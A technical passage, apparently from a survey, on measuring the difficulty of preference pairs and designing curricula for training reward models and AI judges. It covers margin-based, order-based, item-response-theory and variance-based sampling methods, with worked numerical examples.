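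Response length also complicates the measure because the log ratio in each implicit reward is a sum over every token (a word or part of a word). Suppose the better response has 100 tokens and a total log ratio of 5, while the worse one has 400 tokens and a total of 8. With β at 1, the margin is −3. Per token, the ratios are 0.05 and 0.02, so the margin is +0.03 and the ranking reverses. *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (2024) describes a workflow that computes both the summed and per-token margins and selects pairs with the largest or smallest margin.

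### A pair on which two measures disagree

*Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a pair from a dataset labelled by a reward model. The reward model's margin on the pair is 6.2, and the implicit margin of the language model to be trained is −5.5.

In the Bradley-Terry formula, a margin of 6.2 means a probability of 0.998 that the response labelled as better really is better, so the pair is very easy by the reward model's measure. A margin of −5.5 means a probability of 0.004, so the pair is extremely hard by the implicit measure, and the loss would give it almost the maximum gradient weight. But the response labelled as worse is the correct answer, so the language model was right to prefer it, and training on the pair would have taught the model an error.

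One way to find useful pairs is to subtract the implicit margin from the reward model's margin, which measures how far the language model still has to move. Here that gives 6.2 − (−5.5) = 11.7, nearly seven times the dataset's average, so the mislabelled pair looks like one of the most valuable. Huang and colleagues instead subtract the absolute value of the implicit margin. This gives 0.7, below the average of about 1.3, so the pair is not selected. They had GPT-4 rejudge the top tenth of pairs by each method, and GPT-4 agreed with the labels notably more often on the pairs from the second method.

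The correction can also exclude useful pairs. If the label had been right and the language model confidently wrong, the score would still have been 0.7, and the selection would have lost a pair that could correct a serious mistake. Telling the two situations apart requires evidence from outside the method.

Deng and colleagues bring in such evidence by turning each margin into a probability that the label is right and combining the probabilities. For two sources with probabilities p and q, the combined value is

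pq / (pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)).

If one source gives 0.95 and the other 0.05, the result is 0.5, so the disagreement leaves the pair undecided. If both give 0.8, the result is 0.94. The formula assumes that the sources err independently, which is doubtful for two reward models trained on similar data. Both papers report results for language models trained directly on preferences, so they give only indirect evidence that the measures work for reward models and AI judges.

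### Verdicts in both orders

A judge has no reward margin, so its verdict accuracy on a pair is used to measure difficulty instead. This requires no extra sampling for pairs in the current batch, because outcome-based training already produces a group of verdicts on each.

Correct verdicts need to be counted separately for each presentation order. Suppose a judge always picks the response shown first. If it gives four verdicts in each order, it is right all four times in one order and never in the other, so its accuracy is 0.5, the same as for a judge that guesses. Singh and colleagues used a stricter rule that gives credit only when the judge is right in both orders. The biased judge scores 0 under this rule, which distinguishes it from the guessing judge. Li, Tu and colleagues also apply the rule when they test judges.

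Comparing the orders also makes it possible to estimate difficulty without any label. Feng and colleagues' test suite, SAGE, shows a judge every pair of answers to a question in both orders and allows ties. For each question it computes

instability = number of pairs with inconsistent verdicts / number of pairs.

Across thirteen judges, instability had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the error rate on labelled questions from RewardBench 2. But a judge that always preferred the longer answer would be perfectly stable, so instability doesn't detect pairs on which surface features consistently mislead a judge.

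### Who wrote the responses

SAGE also shows how far generator strength can measure a pair's difficulty. It has 650 questions with six answers each, which makes 15 pairs per question. In the easy version, six models of very different ability wrote the answers, from Gemini 2.5 Pro down to a 1-billion-parameter Llama. In the hard version, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six.

The average instability of the thirteen judges rose from 0.15 on the easy version to 0.41 on the hard one. Feng and colleagues put the increase at approximately 200%, but it varied a lot between judges. Instability rose from 0.072 to 0.250 (247%) for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.279 to 0.464 (66%) for Claude 3 Haiku. The result does not seem to depend on Gemini's writing style. When they had a Qwen model write the hard answers instead, the instability of the one judge they retested changed only from 0.388 to 0.386.

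People also had trouble with the close answers. On a sample of 50 questions, human instability was 0.145 on the easy version and 0.332 on the hard one. These figures are not comparable with the judges' because different people saw the two orders. The human figures measure disagreement between people, while a judge's instability measures how inconsistent the same judge is across the two orders. The human figures do suggest that some labels on close pairs depend on who provided them.

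Generator strength only reflects the average quality of a model's answers, though. A weak model sometimes answers well, and the same model can write both an excellent answer and a poor one. Even in SAGE, Claude 3 Haiku was more stable on the hard version's mathematics questions (0.292) than on the easy version's (0.367).

### Does difficulty belong to the pair or to the model?

If a pair's difficulty did not depend on which model judged it, a developer could measure it once with any model and reuse the result. Men, Jin and colleagues (2025) found some support for this in *Agent-RewardBench*, a benchmark that tests whether models can judge the steps of AI agents that, for example, navigate websites or plan journeys. For each task, they drew ten candidate pairs and had three small models judge every pair in both orders. They kept mainly pairs of medium difficulty, and people then removed faulty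 ones, leaving 1,136. Pairs that were hard for the small models were also relatively hard for models not used in the selection.

Despite this agreement, models do not rank in the same order on every kind of pair. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more accurate than the much smaller Phi-3.5-vision on the planning pairs (71.2% vs. 47.8%) but less accurate on the safety pairs (22.4% vs. 51.9%). SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct showed a similar reversal on RM-Bench.

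SAGE found that the same pairs became easier when the judge changed. Training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as a judge lowered its instability on the hard version from 0.573 to 0.440. Having a judge write its criteria once for each question, and then apply them to every pair, reduced instability by 16.1% without any training. But training raised the instability of one 3-billion-parameter model from 0.687 to 0.757.

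Difficulty depends on both the pair and the evaluator. A small model can remove, with little compute, pairs that nearly any evaluator would rank correctly, but only the evaluator's own results show which remaining pairs are hard for it.

### One scale for pairs and evaluators

Item response theory, which psychologists developed for designing tests, gives this joint dependence a formula. In its simplest version, the Rasch model, each test item has a difficulty b and each learner an ability θ. The probability of a right answer is

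P(right) = σ(θ − b).

The Bradley-Terry formula can also give the chance that a learner gets an item right, with the learner and the item in place of the two responses. When the learner's ability equals the item's difficulty, that chance is one half. Ability and difficulty are on the same scale, unlike a rating gap and an accuracy, so a curriculum can compare them directly. For the same number of right answers, a learner's estimated ability is also higher if the items were harder.

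*A Psychology-based Unified Dynamic Framework for Curriculum Learning* (Meng, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) presents PUDF, a four-step curriculum method based on this model. The learners were text classifiers, not evaluators, and did tasks such as deciding whether a film review is positive.

1. Ten kinds of language model attempt every training item, and the pattern of right and wrong answers determines each item's difficulty.
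2. Before each pass through the data, the learner attempts 1,000 random items, and the method finds the ability that makes its results most likely.
3. The learner trains on the items whose difficulty is no higher than its ability.
4. The cycle repeats. If ability has not risen for two passes, the method raises the estimate by 0.1 so that new items can enter.

In Meng and colleagues' illustration, four items have difficulties of 0.1, 1.3, 1.7 and 2.1, and the learner's ability is 1.5. The learner's chances of success on them are 80%, 55%, 45% and 35%, so it trains on the first two.

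Over six tasks, PUDF raised the average accuracy of the DeBERTaV3 classifier from 90.0% to 91.0% and cut training time from 179 to 97 minutes. Meng and colleagues treat the computation needed to run the ten models as a one-off that later training runs can share. They also replaced PUDF's parts one at a time. With the same difficulties but a fixed schedule, accuracy was at most 90.1%. With the adaptive schedule but sentence length as the measure of difficulty, it fell to 87.9%, so an adaptive curriculum with a poor measure of difficulty can evidently do worse than ordinary training.

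Applying the idea to evaluators would take some changes. A judge that guesses is right half the time, while the Rasch probability falls towards zero as items get harder. Some versions of the theory add a guessing term, which for pairs would give

P(right) = 0.5 + 0.5 · σ(θ − b).

Under this formula, a judge has a 75% chance of choosing correctly when a pair's difficulty equals the judge's ability. But misleading pairs can push accuracy well below one half, which neither formula handles properly. The model also assumes that a more able learner does better on every item, and the safety pairs in Agent-RewardBench violate that assumption. Estimating a separate ability for each kind of pair would help with some of these problems. Mislabelled items are also a problem because they look hard. The hardest film-review items in PUDF included fragments such as "rooting against ," and a few items that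 seem to have the wrong label.

### Why one measurement misleads

An adaptive curriculum needs up-to-date estimates of difficulty, but the most obvious one, the model's latest result on each item, can be unreliable. In *Rethinking the Sampling Criteria in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, Kong, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve mathematics problems, with eight attempts each time a problem came up. Each problem's pass rate, the share of attempts that succeeded, generally rose over training but fluctuated considerably from one measurement to the next.

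Two of the problems ended with a pass rate of 1, one after coming up 6 times and the other after 25. When Kong and colleagues had the model attempt each problem 32 times, it solved the first every time but the second only 69% of the time. Chance alone can give the second problem a pass rate of 1, because a model with a true success rate of 69% on a problem will solve it eight times out of eight about 5% of the time. In a training set of thousands of problems, that will happen often.

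Their remedy is to compare each result with what the model's record predicts. If C is the model's competence and D the problem's difficulty so far, then

surprise = σ(C − D) − pass rate.

A problem's new difficulty, D, is the average of all its surprises so far, and the model's competence, C, is the negative of the average difficulty across all problems. Suppose C and D both start at 0 and the model solves a problem on two of eight attempts. The expected rate is 0.5, so the surprise is 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25, and the difficulty becomes 0.25. If the model then solves the problem on six of eight attempts while C is still 0, the expected rate is 0.44, the surprise is 0.44 − 0.75 = −0.31, and the difficulty falls to −0.03. The pass rate has tripled, but the difficulty estimate has moved only from somewhat hard to about average.

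The averaging makes the estimate steadier but slower to change. By the 25th measurement, a new result counts for only 4% of the average, so the estimate can lag when a model suddenly improves. Giving recent results more weight would make the estimate react faster but also make it noisier.

Kong and colleagues studied problem solvers, but small samples affect judges in the same way. With eight verdicts and a true accuracy of 0.5, the measured accuracy has a standard deviation of 0.18, so values around 0.3 or 0.7 would not be unusual. A reward model gives the same pair the same score each time, so it has no such sampling noise, although its margins still shift during training.

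### Hard prompts and hard comparisons

A solver's pass rate measures how hard a prompt is to answer, which can differ from how hard it is for an evaluator to tell two answers apart. For example, an evaluator can easily compare a proof of a difficult theorem with a refusal, but may find it very hard to choose between two birthday greetings, even though greetings are easy to write.

Li, Geng and colleagues built a curriculum for DPO that sorts pairs into a grid, with the difficulty of the prompt and of the comparison measured separately. For the prompt, they sample ten responses from the reference model and compute the perplexity of each, which is how unexpected the text is to another language model. The standard deviation of the ten values is the prompt's complexity. For the comparison, they use the absolute difference between the two responses' ratings. The correlation between the two measures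 was only 0.12 on one dataset and 0.08 on another, so a curriculum that sorts by the rating difference leaves prompts in almost random order of complexity.

The perplexity measure agreed reasonably well with people's ratings of 500 prompts (rank correlation 0.68). It may partly measure how open-ended a prompt is, since a request for a poem allows very different responses but doesn't require much reasoning. Li, Geng and colleagues also tested a policy trained with ordinary DPO across the grid. Its win rate against the model it started from differed by up to 15% between pairs with equally clear preferences but different prompt complexity. Win rates describe the policy's own responses, so this difference is not evidence that complex prompts make pairs harder to rank.

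Li, Tu and colleagues come closer to testing that with their tool-use judges. They measured a task's complexity by counting the function calls and arguments in the reference answer. They selected training pairs to favour complex tasks while balancing rating gaps and data sources. When they selected pairs at random instead, average complexity fell from 5.83 to 4.43 and the judge's average accuracy fell from 79.8% to 74.3%. Random selection also lost the balance of gaps and sources, so complexity may explain only part of the drop. But accuracy also peaked at 30,000 training pairs and was lower at 40,000, which they attribute to the less complex tasks that the larger set had to include.

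## How can the mix of pairs follow the evaluator's progress?

Once a developer can measure difficulty, a curriculum needs a rule that turns the measurements into a choice of training pairs. Adaptive methods differ mainly in this rule, and most of them fit the same general loop:

```
divide the held-out pairs into difficulty levels
repeat:
    for each pair in the training pool:
        u[pair] = usefulness of the pair to the current evaluator
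    for each pair in the training pool:
        prob[pair] = (1 - e) * u[pair] / (sum of all u) + e / (number of pairs)
    train the evaluator for K steps on pairs drawn with these probabilities
    measure the evaluator's accuracy on the held-out pairs of each level
    stop if no level has improved for several rounds
```

The constant e, perhaps 0.1, gives every pair some chance of being chosen. Accuracy has to be measured separately on each level because an average can hide a decline. If accuracy falls from 0.95 to 0.85 on easy pairs and rises from 0.55 to 0.65 on hard ones, the average of the two stays the same. The levels should be based on a measure that does not change during training, such as the error rate of several other models.

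Scoring the pool takes a lot of compute when the evaluator is a judge. Eight verdicts on each of 50,000 pairs make 400,000 judgments per round. The judge in *JURIST* writes about 1,200 tokens per judgment, so a round of this size would take about 480 million tokens. Developers can avoid most of this computation by scoring only a sample of the pool or by reusing verdicts that training already produces.

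The rules fall into five families. Much of the evidence comes from solvers, which are models trained to solve problems rather than assess responses.

| Rule | What changes during training | Main evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Time | The pool grows on a schedule | Translation models; reward models for fixed stages |
| Gate | The pool changes when accuracy reaches a threshold or levels off | Solvers and a classifier of user requests |
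| Variance | Pairs with mixed verdicts come up more often | Mathematics solvers |
| Required margin | The loss on each pair | Reward models |
| Gradient alignment | Examples that help on held-out data count for more | A judge of computer programs and a coding solver |

### Pacing by time

The simplest rule needs no measurements during training. *Competence-based Curriculum Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (Platanios, Stretcu and colleagues, 2019) ranks all training sentences by difficulty in advance, for example by length. At step t, the model trains on a random sample from the easiest fraction c(t) of the data. The paper calls c(t) the model's competence, but it depends only on the step number, so the curriculum is static.

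Their main formula is

c(t) = min(1, √(t(1 − c₀²)/T + c₀²)),

where c₀ is the share available at the start and T is the step at which the whole set becomes available. The square root comes from an argument about how often the model sees new examples. As the pool grows, each new example is less likely to come up in a batch, so new examples should arrive more slowly. Platanios and colleagues therefore made the growth rate inversely proportional to the size of the pool:

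dc/dt = P/c.

Multiplying by c and integrating gives c² = 2Pt + c₀², and setting c(T) = 1 gives P = (1 − c₀²)/2T. With c₀ = 0.01, the value used throughout the paper, half the data is available after a quarter of the schedule. Linear growth would make only 26% available by then.

To choose T, they first trained a model without a curriculum and counted the steps it took to reach about 90% of its final score. The curriculum cut the time needed to match ordinary training by up to 70% and raised the final score by up to 2.2 points of BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. Higher roots open the pool faster at first, and the higher the root, the closer the results came to those of ordinary training.

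A schedule like this cannot respond if an evaluator learns faster or slower than expected. *Dynamic Curriculum Learning for Low-Resource Neural Machine Translation* (2020) makes the curriculum adaptive by replacing the step number with the model's measured performance on held-out text, because models with little training data improve slowly at first. An evaluator's held-out accuracy could serve the same purpose. In *Curriculum-RLAIF*, Lin and colleagues instead tried re-sorting pairs by the reward model's own margin.

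### Gates that open and close

A gate adds harder pairs when accuracy reaches a set value. Suppose medium pairs join the pool once a judge gets 80% of 200 held-out easy pairs right. A judge with a true accuracy of 77% has about one chance in six of passing this test by luck. Using two thresholds, such as adding medium pairs at 80% and removing them below 70%, stops this noise from switching the pool back and forth.

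A gate can also open when accuracy stops rising. *Improving Generalization in Intent Detection* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to work out which service a user wants. The model trained on the full dataset until its validation accuracy levelled off, and then only on hard examples, which were those not always answered correctly in an earlier training run. The first stage included every example, not just easy ones, because the untrained model did badly on all of them. Because the hard examples came from an earlier run, the selection did not reflect what the model could do when the second stage began.

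A developer can replace examples one at a time as the model masters them, instead of opening a whole new level. *Improving Data and Reward Design for Scientific Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) does this for science questions. In one version, the model trained on 13,100 questions per pass from a pool of 100,000, which cut the computation per pass by 87%. In a larger version, it trained on 82,400 per pass from a pool of 461,000. This model did better than three others, which were trained on random questions, all but the easiest questions, and only hard questions. But those models had 100,000 questions per pass, so the larger pool may explain part of the gain.

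#### Stepping back after failure

Some gates also return to easier material. *Bidirectional Curriculum Generation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) began with 200 mathematics problems rated on a ten-level scale. In each round, the model attempted a set of test problems. When it failed one, a second language model wrote easier and reversed versions for training. A reversed version starts from the answer and asks for one of the original conditions. When the model solved a problem, the second model wrote harder versions for the next test. Problems the model failed more than three times went directly into the training set.

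After four rounds and 5,873 training examples, the average score on six benchmarks rose from 44.5 to 60.0. The best model trained on an existing dataset scored 55.8. However, DeepSeek generated the new training data, so some of the gain could come from learning from a stronger model rather than from the changes in difficulty.

In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) re-measured difficulty before each of three rounds by giving a solver up to 256 attempts at every problem. They sorted the problems into five bands, from those solved at the first attempt to those still unsolved after 256. As the solver improved, they dropped the easier bands from training. But when most of the problems were unsolved, they kept the easier bands, because a batch of unsolved problems would produce almost no updates.

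The share of problems solved within 256 attempts ended 10.3 percentage points higher than with ordinary reinforcement learning. Here too, a stronger model helped by writing solutions to 20 hard problems in each round, so the moving range may not explain the whole gain. It is also unclear how far a gate should advance. *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far* (2026) describes it as an open question whether each move to a harder band keeps bringing gains.

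There is less evidence on evaluators. *FairJudge* (2026) trains a judge in three stages and calls this a curriculum, but the stages teach different skills: following explicit criteria, resisting bias and giving consistent verdicts across formats. The difficulty of the pairs does not determine when the judge moves to the next stage.

### Sampling by the variance of verdicts

A gate treats all the pairs in a level alike. Variance sampling works pair by pair, and it follows from how the GRPO algorithm computes updates. Let p be the judge's verdict accuracy on a pair within one group. The 0-or-1 rewards then have an average of p and a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)), so the advantages are

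right verdict: (1 − p)/√(p(1 − p)) = √((1 − p)/p)

wrong verdict: −p/√(p(1 − p)) = −√(p/(1 − p)).

Ignoring signs, the average size of an advantage in the group is 2√(p(1 − p)), as *Actor-Curator* (2026) shows. It equals 1 when p is 0.5 and falls towards 0 as p approaches 0 or 1. The update is a sum in which each verdict's gradient is multiplied by its advantage, which is why a group of identical verdicts, with advantages of zero, contributes nothing. (Implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.)

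Stronger judges waste more of a fixed training set in this way. *JURIST* measured how often an untrained judge's eight verdicts on the same pair of programs were all right or all wrong. On easy programming problems, this happened for 38% of training examples with a 1.7-billion-parameter judge and 70% with an 8-billion-parameter one.

#### A worked example

Variance sampling draws each pair with probability proportional to p(1 − p), the variance of its rewards. Suppose a pool has equal numbers of easy, medium and hard pairs, and the judge has the same accuracy on every pair within a level.

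| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early accuracy | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| p(1 − p) | 0.0475 | 0.1875 | 0.2475 |
| Share of training | 10% | 39% | 51% |
| Later accuracy | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| p(1 − p) | 0.0099 | 0.0900 | 0.2275 |
| Share of training | 3% | 27% | 69% |

Hard pairs make up half of the training from the start, so this is not an easy-first curriculum. The mix follows the judge's progress only by becoming harder.

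For a solver, the same rule can favor easy problems at first. If a solver's success rates on easy, medium and hard problems are 0.50, 0.10 and 0.01, the shares are 71%, 26% and 3%, because it almost never solves the hard problems. A judge that chooses between two responses rarely does much worse than 0.5, so its hard pairs have high variance from the start. Even where variance sampling gives solvers easy problems first, it may not do the same for judges.

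GRPO also gives more weight to hard pairs without special sampling. If all three levels came up equally often in the early stage, hard pairs would get 43% of the total advantage and easy pairs 19%, under the formula 2√(p(1 − p)). Variance sampling helps most clearly by wasting fewer verdicts, because a group whose verdicts all agree has zero advantage. With groups of eight, this would happen for 66% of the easy pairs, 10% of the medium pairs and 1% of the hard pairs.

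#### The bound and its limits

Bae, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, offer a theoretical reason for preferring intermediate difficulty. Reinforcement learning usually maximises the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, with a constant β setting the strength of the penalty. The best policy under this objective multiplies the starting probability of each response by e^(reward/β) and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Bae and colleagues measure how far the starting policy is from this optimum by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For 0-or-1 rewards and a starting success rate of p, it is exactly

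D = log(1 − p + p·e^(1/β)) − p/β.

They expand this in powers of 1/β and keep the terms up to 1/β², which gives the bound

D ≥ p(1 − p)/(2β²).

The right-hand side is zero when p is 0 or 1 and largest when p is 0.5. They conclude that examples of intermediate difficulty are the most useful for training.

This bound is only approximate, because its derivation assumes that β is large and drops the remaining terms. At a success rate of 0.5 and β = 1, the exact divergence is 0.120, slightly below the supposed minimum of 0.125. When β is small, the peak also moves away from 0.5. At β = 0.1, the divergence is 6.7 for a success rate of 0.1 and 4.3 for a success rate of 0.5. The size of GRPO's advantages is a better argument for intermediate difficulty, since it peaks at a success rate of 0.5 for any β.

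#### Filtering during training

Bae and colleagues tested the idea on models that solve mathematics problems, using a filter instead of proportional sampling. The model attempts each problem 16 times, and the problem enters the batch only if the model's success rate is within a chosen range. This continues until the batch has 16 problems, so filtering never shrinks the batch.

For a 3-billion-parameter model, the average score on five benchmarks was 26.3% without filtering. Removing only the problems with success rates of 0 or 1 raised it to 27.3%, and keeping only those with rates between 0.3 and 0.7 raised it to 30.1%. Filters that removed only the easiest or only the hardest problems did worse than no filter, with scores between 23.8% and 25.9%. For a 7-billion-parameter model, keeping the 0.3 to 0.7 range raised the average from 39.6% to 41.8%.

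The one-sided results seem quite noisy. Removing only the problems the model never solved lowered the score to 24.9%, even though those problems provide no signal about correctness. One benchmark has only 30 problems, so a single problem changes its score by 3.3 points. Differences of a point or two in the averages may be noise.

Static filters, applied before training and based on a single measurement, reached at most 28.4%. The best one used a larger model's success rates and did better than a filter based on the untrained solver's own. In the experiments in *AdaCuRL* (2025), however, the model's own difficulty estimates worked better than a stronger model's.

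When examples were filtered during training with the narrowest range, 0.4 to 0.6, the model overtook ordinary training in less than half as many updates, but it needed many more attempts to fill each batch. Fixed ranges can also become outdated when the reward is more complex than right or wrong. *MATCH* (2026) criticises an earlier method for training models to use tools because its thresholds stayed the same as the model improved, which made the selected examples less informative.

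A reward model gives no repeated verdicts, but a developer could replace p with the probability q = σ(margin) that the model assigns to the label. Sampling by q(1 − q) would avoid pairs that the model ranks wrongly with high confidence. That would exclude many mislabelled pairs, but also the real mistakes that the Bradley-Terry loss weights most heavily.

### When a success rate of one half means guessing

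For a mathematics solver, a success rate of 0.5 is evidence of partial skill, because random guesses are almost never right, but a judge can get 0.5 by guessing. The pairs that variance sampling draws most often may therefore be ones the judge knows nothing about, such as the pair with two melting points for gallium, or ones with no right answer, such as two equally good birthday greetings.

These pairs also produce the largest updates, even though the right verdicts on them may be guesses. If four of eight verdicts are right, each verdict has an advantage of +1 or −1. Counting attempts until the first success, as Cai and colleagues do for solvers, would not reveal the guessing, because a judge that guesses is right at least once in eight attempts 99.6% of the time.

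Measurements in *JURIST* suggest that guessing explains only some of the verdicts on hard problems. The untrained 1.7-billion-parameter judge had an average accuracy of 0.497 on them, about what guessing would give, but the average of √(p(1 − p)) over these examples was only 0.284. Guessing independently on every verdict would give about 0.46, so the judge must have been consistent on many examples, right on some and wrong on others. Position bias could produce the same pattern if the two programs appeared in the same order each time.

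Variance sampling therefore needs more than the average accuracy of a level. If the judge in the worked example were always right on 55% of the hard pairs and always wrong on the rest, its average accuracy would still be 0.55, but none of those pairs would produce an update. A sampler that relied on the average would waste half its computation on them.

Counting a success only if the judge is right in both orders deals with position bias but is less effective against guessing. A judge that guesses independently in each order succeeds a quarter of the time, which still gives a variance of 0.19, compared with a maximum of 0.25.

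Another possibility is to correct for chance. Suppose the judge knows the answer to a pair with probability k and otherwise guesses. Its accuracy is then

p = k + (1 − k)/2, so k = 2p − 1.

Sampling in proportion to k(1 − k) favours pairs with an accuracy of 0.75 and never selects pairs at 0.5. In the worked example, the shares of easy, medium and hard pairs would be 21%, 58% and 21% early on, and 5%, 41% and 54% later. Unlike plain variance sampling, this rule starts with mostly medium pairs and shifts towards hard ones as the judge improves.

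The suggested correction still needs testing, and it has a weakness with pairs that mislead the judge. Accuracy on such a pair can be well below 0.5, which makes k negative. A sampler that set negative values to zero would never draw these pairs, even though they could correct a shortcut. It would need to reserve some draws for them, preferably only for those with reliable labels.

### Changing the loss instead of the sample

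The methods so far change which pairs the evaluator sees. *APLOT* leaves the sample alone and changes the loss for reward models by requiring a larger margin on harder pairs:

loss = −log σ(m − μ),

where m is the reward model's margin and μ is the required margin. A fixed μ would treat all pairs alike, so *APLOT* recalculates it for each pair in every batch. It starts by giving each combination of a better response i and a worse response j in the batch a cost:

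cost = γ × similarity + (1 − γ) × (1 − σ(r_i − r_j)).

The similarity is the cosine similarity between the model's representations of the two responses, and r_i and r_j are their scores. The cost is high if the representations are similar and the scores barely differ. In the experiments, γ = 0.5 worked best. Optimal transport then matches all the better responses in the batch with the worse ones at low cost. The required margin for a pair is the sum of its better response's costs, weighted by this matching.

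Suppose for simplicity that each better response is matched only with its own worse response, so that μ equals the pair's cost. A hard pair with a similarity of 0.9 and a margin of 0 has a cost of 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70. Its gradient weight rises from 0.50 to σ(0.70) = 0.67. An easy pair with a similarity of 0.2 and a margin of 4 has a cost of 0.11, and its weight rises only from 0.018 to 0.020.

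The full calculation also compares responses to different prompts. This is questionable, because the Bradley-Terry loss makes scores comparable only between responses to the same prompt.

In one experiment, a 2-billion-parameter reward model trained on 40,000 pairs scored 74.1% on RewardBench, compared with 64.5% for the plain Bradley-Terry loss and 66.1% for a fixed required margin of 1. The two comparison figures came from an earlier paper, so other differences in training may have contributed to the gap. On the Chat-Hard category, the new model scored 42.5%, which is below chance. The advantage was much smaller at 8 billion parameters, where the new model scored 92.1% and a Bradley-Terry model scored 91.8%.

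*APLOT* also did better than the plain loss when 20% of the labels were wrong, averaging 76.2% accuracy on three other tests compared with 72.4%. This is surprising because a mislabelled pair usually has a negative margin, and requiring a margin increases its weight further. At a margin of −2, for example, requiring a margin of 0.7 raises the weight from 0.88 to 0.94. The experiment does not show why the method still helped.

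The method needs a numerical score for each response, so it does not apply directly to judges that write verdicts.

### Choosing pairs that help on held-out data

High variance or a small margin indicates that training on a pair would change the evaluator, but not whether the evaluator would improve. Gradient alignment tests for improvement directly by comparing the update from a training example with the update that would improve performance on trusted held-out examples.

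Xiao, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Socratic-SWE*, used this idea to train a model that both writes and solves programming tasks. To assess a new task, they have the model attempt it several times and estimate the gradient g from the results. They estimate a gradient G from the held-out tasks in the same way. The reward for writing the task is

reward = validity × cos(g, G).

Validity is 1 if the task passes all checks, including that its tests run reliably and that a solution exists, and 0 otherwise. The cosine is 1 if the two gradients point in the same direction, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if opposed. Xiao and colleagues recalculate G periodically because the most useful direction changes as the solver learns.

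After three rounds, the solver's score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repair tasks, rose from 42.6% to 50.4%. The best competing method reached 47.0%. The experiments do not show how much gradient alignment contributed, because Xiao and colleagues did not test the system without the alignment reward. They did test removing other parts, such as the system's record of skills drawn from past attempts, which lowered the score by 4.2 points.

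#### Evidence from a judge

*JURIST* applies the same principle to an evaluator. Its main training set contains older programming problems, with programs by weaker models. A smaller held-out set contains newer or harder problems, with programs by stronger models. After each training step, the method calculates how changing the weight of each training example would affect the judge's loss on the held-out set, and adjusts the weights accordingly. For judges trained with GRPO, the adjustment is proportional to

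√(p(1 − p)) × alignment,

where the alignment is positive if learning from the example would reduce the held-out loss. The first factor is the same as in GRPO's advantages, so an example with unanimous verdicts has no effect. An example with evenly split verdicts gains weight only if it also helps on the held-out set. This may reduce the chance-level problem, because a pair with an arbitrary label has no consistent reason to help.

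The version with the best results learned six weights, one for each combination of three difficulty levels and two websites, rather than a weight for each example. The judge's task was to choose among several programs for the same problem. On hard problems, it chose a working program 71.6% of the time, compared with 69.0% without reweighting. Adding the held-out data to the training set instead gave 67.7%. Midway through training, the weight of an example rose for 60% of hard problems and 62% of medium ones, but only 45% of easy ones. The method increased training time by about 20%.

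This is fairly direct evidence that reweighting difficulty levels during training can help a judge, but the effect is small. The test has only 61 hard problems, so a gain of 2.6 points amounts to fewer than two problems. The difference was statistically significant across ten evaluation runs, but these measure variation in the judge's verdicts, not variation between separately trained judges.

Learned weights also beat a fixed rule that gave rarer combinations more weight, by 2.0 points on hard problems across programs from four generators. That comparison does not isolate the benefit of adapting during training, because the fixed rule used different weights. A better test would train a new judge from the start with the weights learned by the end of training.

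### Replaying easy pairs

As training shifts to hard pairs, an evaluator may forget how to rank easy ones. Two of Singh and colleagues' continually trained judges lost a little accuracy on weak responses in this way. Bae and colleagues saw a similar drop on the easiest problems of one benchmark, although it amounted to only two problems. Their solver answered 38 of 43 correctly (88.4%) without filtering and 36 (83.7%) when it trained only on problems with success rates between 0.3 and 0.7.

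The usual protection is replay, which means continuing to train on some earlier examples. Platanios and colleagues' schedule does this automatically, because its pool grows without losing the easiest examples. *AdaCuRL* also returns to earlier data as it advances. Methods that drop mastered examples, such as the second stage of Feng and colleagues' intent-detection training, need to add replay separately.

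Variance sampling provides some replay when it is needed. If accuracy on easy pairs in the later stage of the worked example fell from 0.99 to 0.80, their share of training would rise from 3% to about a third. But the sampler has to keep measuring accuracy on easy pairs, or the recorded value would stay at 0.99 and their share would not rise. The constant e in the general loop ensures that easy pairs still come up occasionally, so the sampler can detect the drop.

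The choice of easy pairs to replay matters, as well as their number. If the better response in these pairs is nearly always the longer one, replaying them could strengthen the evaluator's reliance on length, which the hard pairs were meant to remove. A developer could balance the replayed pairs by length and formatting, and increase their share of the training mix only if held-out accuracy on easy pairs starts to fall.

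## Does putting easy pairs before hard ones produce a better evaluator?

Experiments so far suggest that training a reward model on easy pairs before hard ones gives it a small advantage over training in random order, and that finishing on artificially easy pairs can undo much of what the model learned from harder pairs. These experiments are less direct than training two reward models on the same pairs, one from easy to hard and the other in random order, and comparing how accurately they rank new pairs.

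### The four stages of Curriculum-RLAIF

The closest experiments are in *Curriculum-RLAIF*. RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a language model rather than a person labels the pairs for the reward model. Lin and colleagues trained reward models for three tasks: avoiding harmful replies, giving helpful replies and summarising Reddit posts. They started from three language models, Gemma-1-2B, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-32B, and trained each in four equal stages, using the easy, middle and hard pairs from the first section:

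1. Contrastive pairs (easy): a deliberately good response against a deliberately bad one.
2. Bridging pairs (middle): an ordinary response against a deliberately bad one.
3. Bridging pairs (middle): a deliberately good response against an ordinary one.
4. Random pairs (hard): two ordinary responses.

In one example, a user complains that a neighbour plays loud music all night. The contrastive pair consists of a sympathetic reply and one that swears. In the random pair, one reply suggests asking the neighbour nicely and the other says it must be tough, so the better reply is much less obvious.

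Lin and colleagues used LLaMA-3.3-70B to label the random pairs and GPT-4o to check the labels of the bridging pairs, which come from prompting. When Gemma wrote the responses, GPT-4o preferred the supposedly worse one in 11–15% of cases and called a tie in another 7–14%. With Qwen, it preferred the supposedly worse response in only 1–3%. A weak generator therefore adds a fair amount of label noise to the middle stages.

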